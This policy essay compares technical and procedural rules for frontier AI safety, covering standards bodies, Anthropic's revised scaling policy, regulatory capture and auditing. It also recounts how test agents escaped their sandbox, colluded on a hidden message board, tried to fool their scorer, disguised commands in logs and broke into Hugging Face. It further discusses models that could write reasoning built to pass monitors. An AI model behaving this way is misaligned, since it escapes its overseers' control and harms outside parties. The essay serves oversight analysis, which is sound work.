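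*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific the requirements should be for nine safety practices listed by the British government. It considers how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour reduces it, and how often the requirement would need updating. Its conclusions on eight of the nine are roughly as follows.

| Practice | How specific a rule should be | Main reason |
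|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know fairly well what to ask for |
| Reporting ordinary software flaws | Fairly specific | Established reward programmes offer a pattern |
| Marking AI-generated content | Fairly specific | Other fields have standards to borrow |
| Security, including protection of weights | In between | Security experts know a lot, but attacks on AI are partly new |
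| Testing for dangerous abilities | General | The science is young and methods vary by model |
| Capability thresholds and safeguards | General | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | General | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checking training data | General | Nobody knows the full range of risks |

They wrote this in July 2024 and said they were quite uncertain about where to place many of the practices. The European code, published a year later, fits their ranking fairly well, because its most detailed requirements concern the theft of weights. But the ranking is awkward for a standards body, because specific rules would go out of date soonest for the practices that most directly show whether a model is dangerous.

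### Do procedures last longer?

Even a procedure that sounds general, such as a duty to assess risks before acting, contains assumptions about technology, including when a model can do harm and what an inspector will be able to see. If one of these assumptions stops being true, a company can keep following the procedure without making anyone safer.

Google, Hassabis and OpenAI tie their main checks on a new model to its public release. Unlike Thomas's tests, those checks would miss harm during training or internal use. A company might let a model write code on its own servers for months before a release-based duty applied. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same gap, and AI agents did cause harm in 2026 while their developers were still testing them.

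The AI Act shows how a whole set of procedures can go out of date. Gardhouse and colleagues argue it tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides neatly among the people involved. AI agents fit none of these assumptions well. Anthropic once had its Claude model run a small vending business in its office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Some months later an improved version did much better in that office, but at the Wall Street Journal's office the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

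An inspector who assessed the first office, however carefully, would have learned little about the second. Still, the European procedures lasted longer than the tests. This criticism came about five years after the Act was proposed, roughly four times as long as Tier 4 lasted.

More technical procedures could age faster. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a rule could require developers to monitor that reasoning for signs of deception. Such monitoring can currently reveal a good deal. While examining SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2's reasoning on one problem drew on release notes describing a later change to the software, a sign that the model had seen related material in training.

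The duty depends on the written reasoning continuing to reflect how the model reaches its answer. Later models might reason more without writing it down, or learn in training to write reasoning that passes monitoring. A developer could then monitor every line, keep perfect records and still miss the deception. Hassabis's requirement that reasoning stay readable would help, but it is a substantive rule, because it restricts how developers build their models. In this case the procedure needs such a rule to stay useful.

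The results of a procedure can go out of date much sooner than the procedure itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically if an assumption fails. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, respond to major events such as a new release, and use software to continuously monitor a system's behavior for changes.

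A standards body could treat its own rules the same way. It might publish a break-in test with a note that it expires when any model scores above 90 percent or when someone finds the answers in training data. A procedure could expire too, for example if researchers showed that written reasoning no longer revealed planted deception. This matters because an outdated procedure is easy to overlook. People can see that a test has stopped working when every model scores 98 percent, but they can still complete and sign a risk assessment that uses last year's questions without noticing that it is out of date.

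### Leaving the newest problems to faster organisations

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should write fairly general standards for management and process, deal with "trailing-edge" issues on which experts largely agree, and leave "leading-edge" issues, such as new ways to evaluate a model, to other organisations. They suggest government AI safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which already publishes safety benchmarks. An ISO standard might then require a company to test for dangerous abilities, while a faster organisation supplied the current test.

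One alternative is to replace the traditional standards bodies altogether, as happened with the internet, whose standards came largely from a newer organisation after ISO had little success. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together. A safety standard mostly protects other people, so companies have less reason to write a demanding one without outside pressure. Traditional bodies already have links to governments and certification schemes that can provide some of that pressure. The other alternative, speeding up the traditional bodies, could weaken the consensus that makes governments trust them and still leave them slower than their rivals.

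Their evidence concerns fairness in language models, and they say the case isn't meant to represent every area. Fairness is probably harder to standardise than catastrophic risk in one respect, because countries' laws and values differ. One interviewee noted that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. Almost every government opposes home-made biological weapons, but a good test for them may contain secrets that dozens of national delegations could not safely share, which is another reason to give that work to a smaller organisation.

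This division of labour gives the fast-moving work to a partner better able to do it, but the partner still has to find new test questions, check them more carefully than those in SWE-bench Verified were checked, and set a new pass mark each time. If a government or court treats the partner's latest test as part of the ISO standard, the partner will also gain much of the standard's authority without its slow safeguards against capture.

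### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues would rather have governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and turn more of them into specific rules as good practices emerge and regulators gain experience. Regulators and outside experts would closely supervise how developers met the principles. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its model is safe enough, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

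Starting with principles does not mean starting with procedures. "Keep risks acceptable" is a very loose rule about outcomes, while a requirement for exactly thirty days of testing is procedural but highly specific, and could become outdated just as a required test score can. In their account, either type of rule goes out of date because of its specific content.

They accept that principles are more expensive to enforce than specific rules and give companies less certainty. In 2024 they thought this was tolerable because the few frontier developers were rich enough to cope. They say specific rules would become more attractive if adequate safeguards existed, if people outside the companies could develop them equally well, or if legal certainty became a central aim. Certainty has probably become more important to the developers since the US government suddenly restricted new models in June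 2026, but that doesn't mean anyone knows which safeguards are adequate.

Schuett and colleagues also disagree with Roberts and Ziosi about who should write detailed tests. They think developers have such an advantage in drawing out a model's full abilities that even voluntary testing standards should stay general for now. Roberts and Ziosi are more confident that safety institutes and industry groups can write detailed specifications. Their view has become easier to defend as those organisations have published more tests, but the faults in FrontierMath show that outside experts still make serious mistakes.

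It is also hard to know when a practice has matured. By 2025 SWE-bench Verified looked mature, because engineers had checked it and leading developers routinely reported their scores. A regulator that waited for such signs would have written the test into a rule shortly before OpenAI stopped using it. A standards body may do better to ask whether a rule's technical content is likely to last much longer than the body would need to replace it. Even a committee that takes three years to replace a rule could sensibly write a standard form for reporting incidents, but only an organisation that can replace its tests within months should put a list of break-in tasks in a rule.

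## Who has the knowledge and the incentive to write the technical rules?

Most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that would have to pass the tests. They could probably write better technical rules than anyone else, but strict rules would make their employers lose time and customers. Supporters of common technical rules therefore doubt that a company will write demanding rules for itself, while those who favor procedural rules think that probably no one outside the company knows enough to write better ones.

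### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The pledge applied whatever other companies did.

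Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts make new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its current protections and advise policymakers. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally.

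Anthropic gave up the pledge mainly because of competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

An appendix to Anthropic's policy keeps a conditional commitment to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. But if only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it but may not delay. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*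 (2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers release more powerful models before the trials end. The company also feared that it could not build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites the research institute RAND, which describes its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

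Thomas argues that competition left Anthropic no choice, and that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by shortening its safety tests. His account of Anthropic is too simple. A common rule would ease that pressure, but whoever wrote it would face the same ambiguous biology tests. Pressure between companies has also encouraged safety measures. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic says its own filters and other current safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Voluntary rules may therefore spread while they are easy to follow and weaken when they become hard to follow, though this relies on Anthropic's own explanation for dropping a demanding promise.

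### When a common rule changes behaviour

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between a common technical minimum and a duty to follow one's own framework. Companies A and B share a $16 billion market. They split it equally if they release their models at the same time, but if one releases first, it takes $11 billion and leaves the other $5 billion. Careful testing costs a company $1 billion and delays its release. Every release without careful testing costs each company $2 billion in expected losses, because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry.

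| Profit of A, then B, in billions | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 7, 7 | 2, 9 |
| **A is hasty** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

A and B each earn $2 billion more by being hasty, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and earn $4 billion each, although they would have earned $7 billion each if both had been careful.

Suppose a standards body introduces a test that only a carefully prepared model can pass, and the expected penalty for releasing a model that hasn't passed is *F* billion dollars. A hasty company earns 9 − *F* against a careful rival, or 4 − *F* against a hasty one. Being careful earns more in both cases if *F* is more than 2. If the body catches half of violations, the fine has to exceed $4 billion. California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A fine of that size wouldn't change either company's choice in this example, though an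 order to withdraw the model might.

The test also has to distinguish careful work from hasty work. If a hastily developed model can pass, its developer faces no penalty for rushing, and the two companies go back to racing, now with models certified as safe.

If each company has to follow its own framework instead of passing the test, it first decides whether to write a strict framework, which commits it to careful testing, or a lax one, which permits a hasty release. The profits are the same as before, so each earns $2 billion more from a lax framework whatever its rival writes. Both write lax frameworks, follow them and earn $4 billion each. No penalty for a breach, however large, changes this, because neither company breaks its promises.

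The duty could still change behaviour if customers cared enough about the promises. Each company would want a strict, audited framework if it brought in more than $2 billion of extra business, but customers would need to be able to tell it from a lax one.

Conditional promises could work too. Suppose each company commits to careful testing if its rival makes the same commitment. Each earns $7 billion if both do. If a company writes a lax framework instead, its rival is free to rush as well, and the company earns only $4 billion. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safety measures follows a similar logic, and a law that enforced frameworks would make such promises more believable.

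But each company would have to know what the other was doing, and they would have to agree on what counts as careful. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. A standards body could define the safeguard and check that both companies had it, but then it would be writing technical rules for both.

Real developers compete repeatedly and some of their staff care about safety for its own sake, so cooperation may be easier than in the example. It may also be harder, because a third developer outside the body's reach could rush and take customers from both.

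### What the developers know and what they don't

Thomas describes much of the information a regulator needs as secret or tacit. A company can hand over its training data and test results, but outsiders may still need the model's builders to explain them. Coglianese and Crum likewise argue that regulators are at a disadvantage, and that if companies are required to manage their own risks, officials don't need to know as much about every model as its developer does.

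One of their examples is a rule that bans developers from using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate by using zip codes and other information that correlates with race, and the ban could make matters worse if it stops developers from looking for the problem. A rule that made developers delete virology papers from their training data might fail similarly, because a capable model could perhaps work out the missing facts from other biology.

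Models also differ in ways that outsiders may not notice. Coglianese and Crum point out that small changes in training can cause large changes in a model's behavior. A method of questioning that reveals one model's dangerous knowledge might therefore miss the same knowledge in another.

A mistake in a common rule would affect every developer at once. Suppose five developers' models share a hidden danger, and any one test has a 20 percent chance of missing it. The chance that all five models pass is 20 percent if the developers use one common test, but about 1 in 3,000 if each uses its own test and the errors are independent.

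However, one dangerous model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If five developers use separate tests, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is about 67 percent, compared with 20 percent if they all use a common test. The 67 percent figure assumes that the tests' errors are independent. In practice they wouldn't be, because the companies read the same research and hire one another's staff. Variety helps mainly if a developer that finds the danger warns the others and they act on the warning. A standards body could get some of the benefits of both approaches by requiring a common test, letting developers add their own, and making them share what they find.

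Anthropic's record gives some support to Coglianese and Crum. In 2024 the company stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it also stopped listing the exact safeguards future models would need, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". If a company with complete access to its own models can't write lasting technical rules for itself, an outside body would struggle to write them for a dozen companies.

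Anthropic recommends that developers argue for the safety of their models and that third parties decide whether the arguments are good enough, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Each developer would still choose which tests to run.

Developers' knowledge advantage may also shrink as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect testing and adjust their behaviour, and argues that access to the weights and training records doesn't solve this. A developer could therefore be fooled as easily as an inspector. Rost compares only six systems of oversight and offers the broader pattern as a hypothesis, partly because the most capable models in the sample also have some of the weakest oversight.

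Outsiders could learn more if they had better access. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies now grant access at their discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Two of the three are former chief AI officials at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The three want multiyear agreements that tie funding from the companies to access, including access to internal models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. They also want to make evaluation a profession with stable careers, because most of the expertise has moved into private companies.

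### Plans that exist only on paper

Coglianese and Crum cite some evidence that procedural rules work. Studies found less toxic air pollution in states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators required food safety plans. Coglianese and Crum don't have comparable evidence for frontier AI, where catastrophes are too rare to count in the same way.

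They accept that companies may "go through the motions" and produce the required documents without changing what they do. To prevent this, they propose audits by officials or by outsiders who can see how a company trained and operated its model. Where a system has already caused trouble, they would also impose tougher requirements, such as more frequent monitoring, more disclosure of test results, or a regulator's approval of the company's plan.

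Their example of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows both the promise and the weakness of this approach. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have told the company to do more testing at night. The reviewer wouldn't have needed to understand the software better than its engineers to see that this testing was lacking. But the company already had a safety procedure, which relied on a human driver to take over if the software failed, and the driver was allegedly watching television on her phone.

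Some of the outside checks in Anthropic's policy go deeper than others. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases outside experts must see an almost complete copy and say publicly whether they disagree with its reasoning.

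This deeper review is compulsory only if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a model that could, by Anthropic's definition, compress two years of AI progress into one. In February Anthropic said its current models did not yet require this review, though it was running trials. A company could therefore pass the yearly review with its documents in order even if no outsider had assessed whether its safeguards were good enough, a limit Anthropic openly acknowledges.

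### Whom the rules would serve

The danger of capture differs for each kind of body, and the complaint by Cohere's Aidan Gomez about a "cartel" applies most strongly to one that writes technical rules. Suppose such a body requires every model to fail a test of hacking ability even after an attacker has removed its safeguards. That would be much harder on developers that publish their weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. A company that keeps its weights secret could argue that the rule shouldn't apply to it. The rule might be a reasonable response to a real danger and also remove a competitor, so outsiders would have trouble telling why the body wrote it.

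This is more serious because an SRO can shut a company out of the market, a power the Cato Institute (2026) stresses. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), raised a similar concern in September. He said companies that want both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He wasn't talking about a standards body. Godoy (2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown. A year earlier, a speech published by the FTC (2025) warned that hasty regulation could "further entrench Big Tech incumbents".

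Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, but OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, according to The Indian Express. If they are right, the companies could work on common tests without the exemption that most alarmed Ferguson.

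Thomas replies that the cost of complying with safety rules would hardly matter to a company that already spends billions on computing power. A supervising agency could also reject unfair rules, and potential competitors could object before the rules took effect. Ferguson's other comments partly support Thomas. In August, Ferguson said the biggest risks to competition were in chips, power and construction, and called competition among developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

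This addresses the complaint about paperwork better than the complaint about biased tests. A rule can be cheap to follow for a company that sells access to a model on its own servers but impossible for one that publishes the model's weights. A company that adapts someone else's open-weight model may also have far less money than a frontier developer.

A body that only enforces procedures has fewer ways to exclude competitors, because each developer chooses its own tests. But it can certify a company for following a poor framework, and its members can influence which dangers the framework must cover. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) criticises Google for proposing a new regulator for dramatic threats such as cyberattacks while leaving most everyday harms to existing law. For example, a newsroom may lose readers because chatbots summarise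 its articles, even though no single act clearly breaks the law.

Gondwe also objects that Google wants its proposed regulator to consider "speed to market in a global race". A delay for more testing could then look like a threat to the national interest. He would give public-interest members a majority on the board, secure the funding by law, publish summaries of audits, and limit how easily officials can move to the companies they oversee.

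Others doubt that industry funding can ever work well. Nguyen and colleagues, like Hadfield and Clark, point to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They add that even a board with a majority of public members can suffer from "composition drift" as those members acquire conflicts of interest. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) cites a former enforcement chief at FINRA who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the example with companies A and B, paying the penalty is cheaper than complying when the expected penalty is less than $2 billion. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

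Thomas replies that technology companies already shape policy through private lobbying, and that a supervised body would at least make them argue in public, with the government and outsiders taking part. This argument supports common technical rules better than it supports voluntary self-regulation. It also exposes a problem with relying on each company's own framework, because the critics fear that companies will write the technical content to suit themselves, and companies already do this when they write their own frameworks.

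Kahn thinks an industry body may be the best option the current administration will accept. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, preferred such a body to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a clear plan for making the tests compulsory.

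Nguyen and colleagues propose using the companies' expertise while giving them less control. Only money from outside the industry would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools and lend engineers to build them, and institutions such as RAND would run the evaluations. For now, Nguyen and colleagues would certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's one-time score, because the science of measurement is immature and models change between tests.

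This is a sensible division, but the paper doesn't say who would provide the independent money. The companies would also keep some influence through the tools, because a body can't easily set a limit on something its equipment can't measure. To resist that influence, the people who define "safe" would need enough technical skill to notice what the tools miss, and enough money to build a test the companies hadn't offered to pay for.

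## Can an auditor check a procedure without a technical standard?

An auditor can check whether a safety procedure exists, whether the company followed it, and whether it works. Suppose a developer has software that watches its AI agents during tests and raises an alarm if one tries to reach an outside system. The auditor can confirm that the procedure exists by reading the policy and seeing the software. To find out whether staff followed it, the auditor can compare the list of tests with the monitoring records and look at what people did after each alarm. The auditor can do both without judging how good the monitoring is.

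To test the monitoring software, the auditor might plant 100 escape attempts and count how many it catches. If it catches 92, the auditor still needs a threshold to judge whether that is enough. The monitoring passes if the company's own framework promises 90 percent, but fails if an industry standard requires 95 percent or the auditor thinks a careful company would accept no less. Whoever sets the threshold must also specify how many attempts are enough, because catching 92 out of 100 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 85 to 96 percent.

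A company can choose a low figure for itself, and a figure in a standard may be out of date. An auditor's judgement can adapt to each case, but honest auditors will disagree, and a client can exploit that. If three auditors each have an independent 30 percent chance of approving a weak procedure, a company that hears all three opinions before hiring one has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one who approves.

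*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, explains that the law lets developers design their own practices and gives government bodies the job of verifying their claims, including claims about how effective the practices are. But an official can only verify a specific claim. An official can check "we catch 90 percent of planted escapes," even if 90 percent is too low, but can check almost nothing in "we monitor our agents effectively." The report lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California must make in implementing the law.

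A developer could present a safety case instead of a test score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed with those used in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. It objects to turning safety cases into "hard standards" because the method relies on fitting the argument to the particular system. But the risk assessment behind a safety case has to set an acceptable level of risk, so an auditor who reviews the argument still needs a criterion, though a broader one than a pass mark.

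They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the system. They think AI safety cases are at risk of this because most cite tests that found nothing wrong as grounds for releasing a finished model. The maker of an aircraft engine also has to explain the design decisions that made the engine safe. If AI developers did the same, an auditor could question decisions made long before release, such as the decision to run a test environment on a server shared with other systems.

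### How much the auditor gets to see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, has the most developed account of what an auditor would need. It defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. These standards include the developer's own policies, applicable regulations, and industry best practices. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

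They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. Level 2 gives them more confidential information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and extends the audit to risks across the whole company. At level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, for both technical and organisational reasons. Catching up may be hard, since systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

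Auditors get more access at higher levels. This can include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material might go only to a few auditors, who would read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

These levels measure how far to trust the auditor's evidence, not how demanding the criterion is. A level 4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had met a very low standard it set for itself. Brundage and colleagues partly deal with this by letting auditors define the metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. They list the danger of auditing becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems to solve. But if each auditor defines its own criteria, two companies with the same safeguards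 may get different verdicts, which a common standard would prevent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 offers a test of these distinctions. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. An agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server that could reach the internet.

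On 8 July agents began reaching the internet through the server. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more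 weight on the explanation that they were searching for answers. Many of the agents probably had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on the package server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team saw part of this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

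On 5 July, after the server failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the cyber tests two days later, but the people leading the response still did not understand why the message board mattered. The agents found a new route on 8 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

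### What an audit in June could have found

We can only infer how an audit would have gone, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. METR did not check OpenAI's report, and OpenAI had excluded the earlier training incidents and its own investigation process from the scope of METR's work.

A procedural audit would have checked whether OpenAI ran these tests in a sandbox, had tested the sandbox, and monitored the network with security software, and whether its staff had a plan for incidents. OpenAI says it did all of this. An auditor who only confirmed that the procedures existed would probably have passed the company a few weeks before the attack.

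An auditor who read the incident records might have done better. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May had not made its significance clear to the people who handled the July outage, and staff let a run continue after finding agents on an unauthorised message board. The auditor wouldn't need a technical standard to ask who made that decision and who else heard about it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

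A yearly audit visit on a random date would have had only about a one in six chance of falling between 12 May, when the first note appeared on the server, and 11 July, when the agents exploited Hugging Face's systems. A continuous record would help. METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

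The result of an audit against OpenAI's own framework would have depended on the framework's wording. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many large training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. If OpenAI had not promised in the framework to cover them, leaving them out was not a breach.

Other parts of the framework were open to dispute. OpenAI promises to halt development at the "critical" level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several safety advocates argued that the research model had reached that level. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, accepted that the wording left room for doubt. The definition refers to unknown flaws "of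 all severity levels", and the flaws the agents used may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold.

A similar dispute had arisen in February, when critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without a safeguard its framework required, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers during internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that autonomy. In July, Johnson pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguard was.

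Even with every document in the company, an auditor could not have settled these disputes without a definition of how many hours of independent work count as long-range autonomy, or which flaws count as severe. An auditor therefore needs some technical definitions to check whether a company has followed its own framework. If the framework lacks them, the auditor must either invent them or accept the company's reading.

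A **technical containment standard** might have looked like the rules OpenAI adopted for itself afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three that bear on the incident:

- A single compromised program or service must not be enough to open a way to the internet.
- Monitoring software must cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
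- After an alarm of the highest priority, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

An inspector applying the monitoring rule in June would have rejected the tests immediately, because the monitors weren't running. The tests would probably have failed under the isolation rule too. The agents could reach the package server, which could reach the internet, so a weakness in one service could connect the agents to the internet. The inspector could have seen this on a network diagram without knowing about any particular flaw, which matters because the agents used previously unknown flaws. A standard that listed known flaws, or simply required a tested sandbox, would have let the set-up pass.

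OpenAI wrote these rules after the attack, when it knew what to look for. It is much less certain that a committee would have thought of them in the spring. OpenAI also estimates that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had already used the incident to improve that system. A containment standard also would not have covered the impossible tasks, which gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. Those would have fallen under a standard on test quality.

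The monitoring also uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Skipping it saves a developer a good deal of money, so companies might leave this kind of safeguard out of their own frameworks unless a common rule required it.

The incident also raises a problem for auditors who rely on a company's records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases it saw were minor, and OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. Still, an auditor who checks whether staff followed a procedure may soon need records that the AI system under examination could not have edited.

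California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. The suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given a flawed test environment and poor oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law, and Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide what counted as adequate containment in July 2026. A ruling could guide later auditors, but it would come long after the break-in.

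### When the client chooses the auditor

Under the White House Accord, an auditor may be lenient with the company that chose it to keep the fee. METR's investigation shows that removing the fee doesn't remove the pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI decided which dates and questions were in scope and could remove any confidential information from the published report except a general description of the terms.

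As long as access is voluntary, an auditor has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it isn't paid. METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to them except where the report noted it. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data they had been given, which improved the report. An auditor without a good relationship might have seen less.

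In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
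| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help find and fix faults |

Depending on their task, the evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. This is much closer to checking whether safeguards work than to checking whether a policy exists. But Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire will act partly as a consultant. If it later had to judge a model it had helped to repair, it would be assessing its own work.

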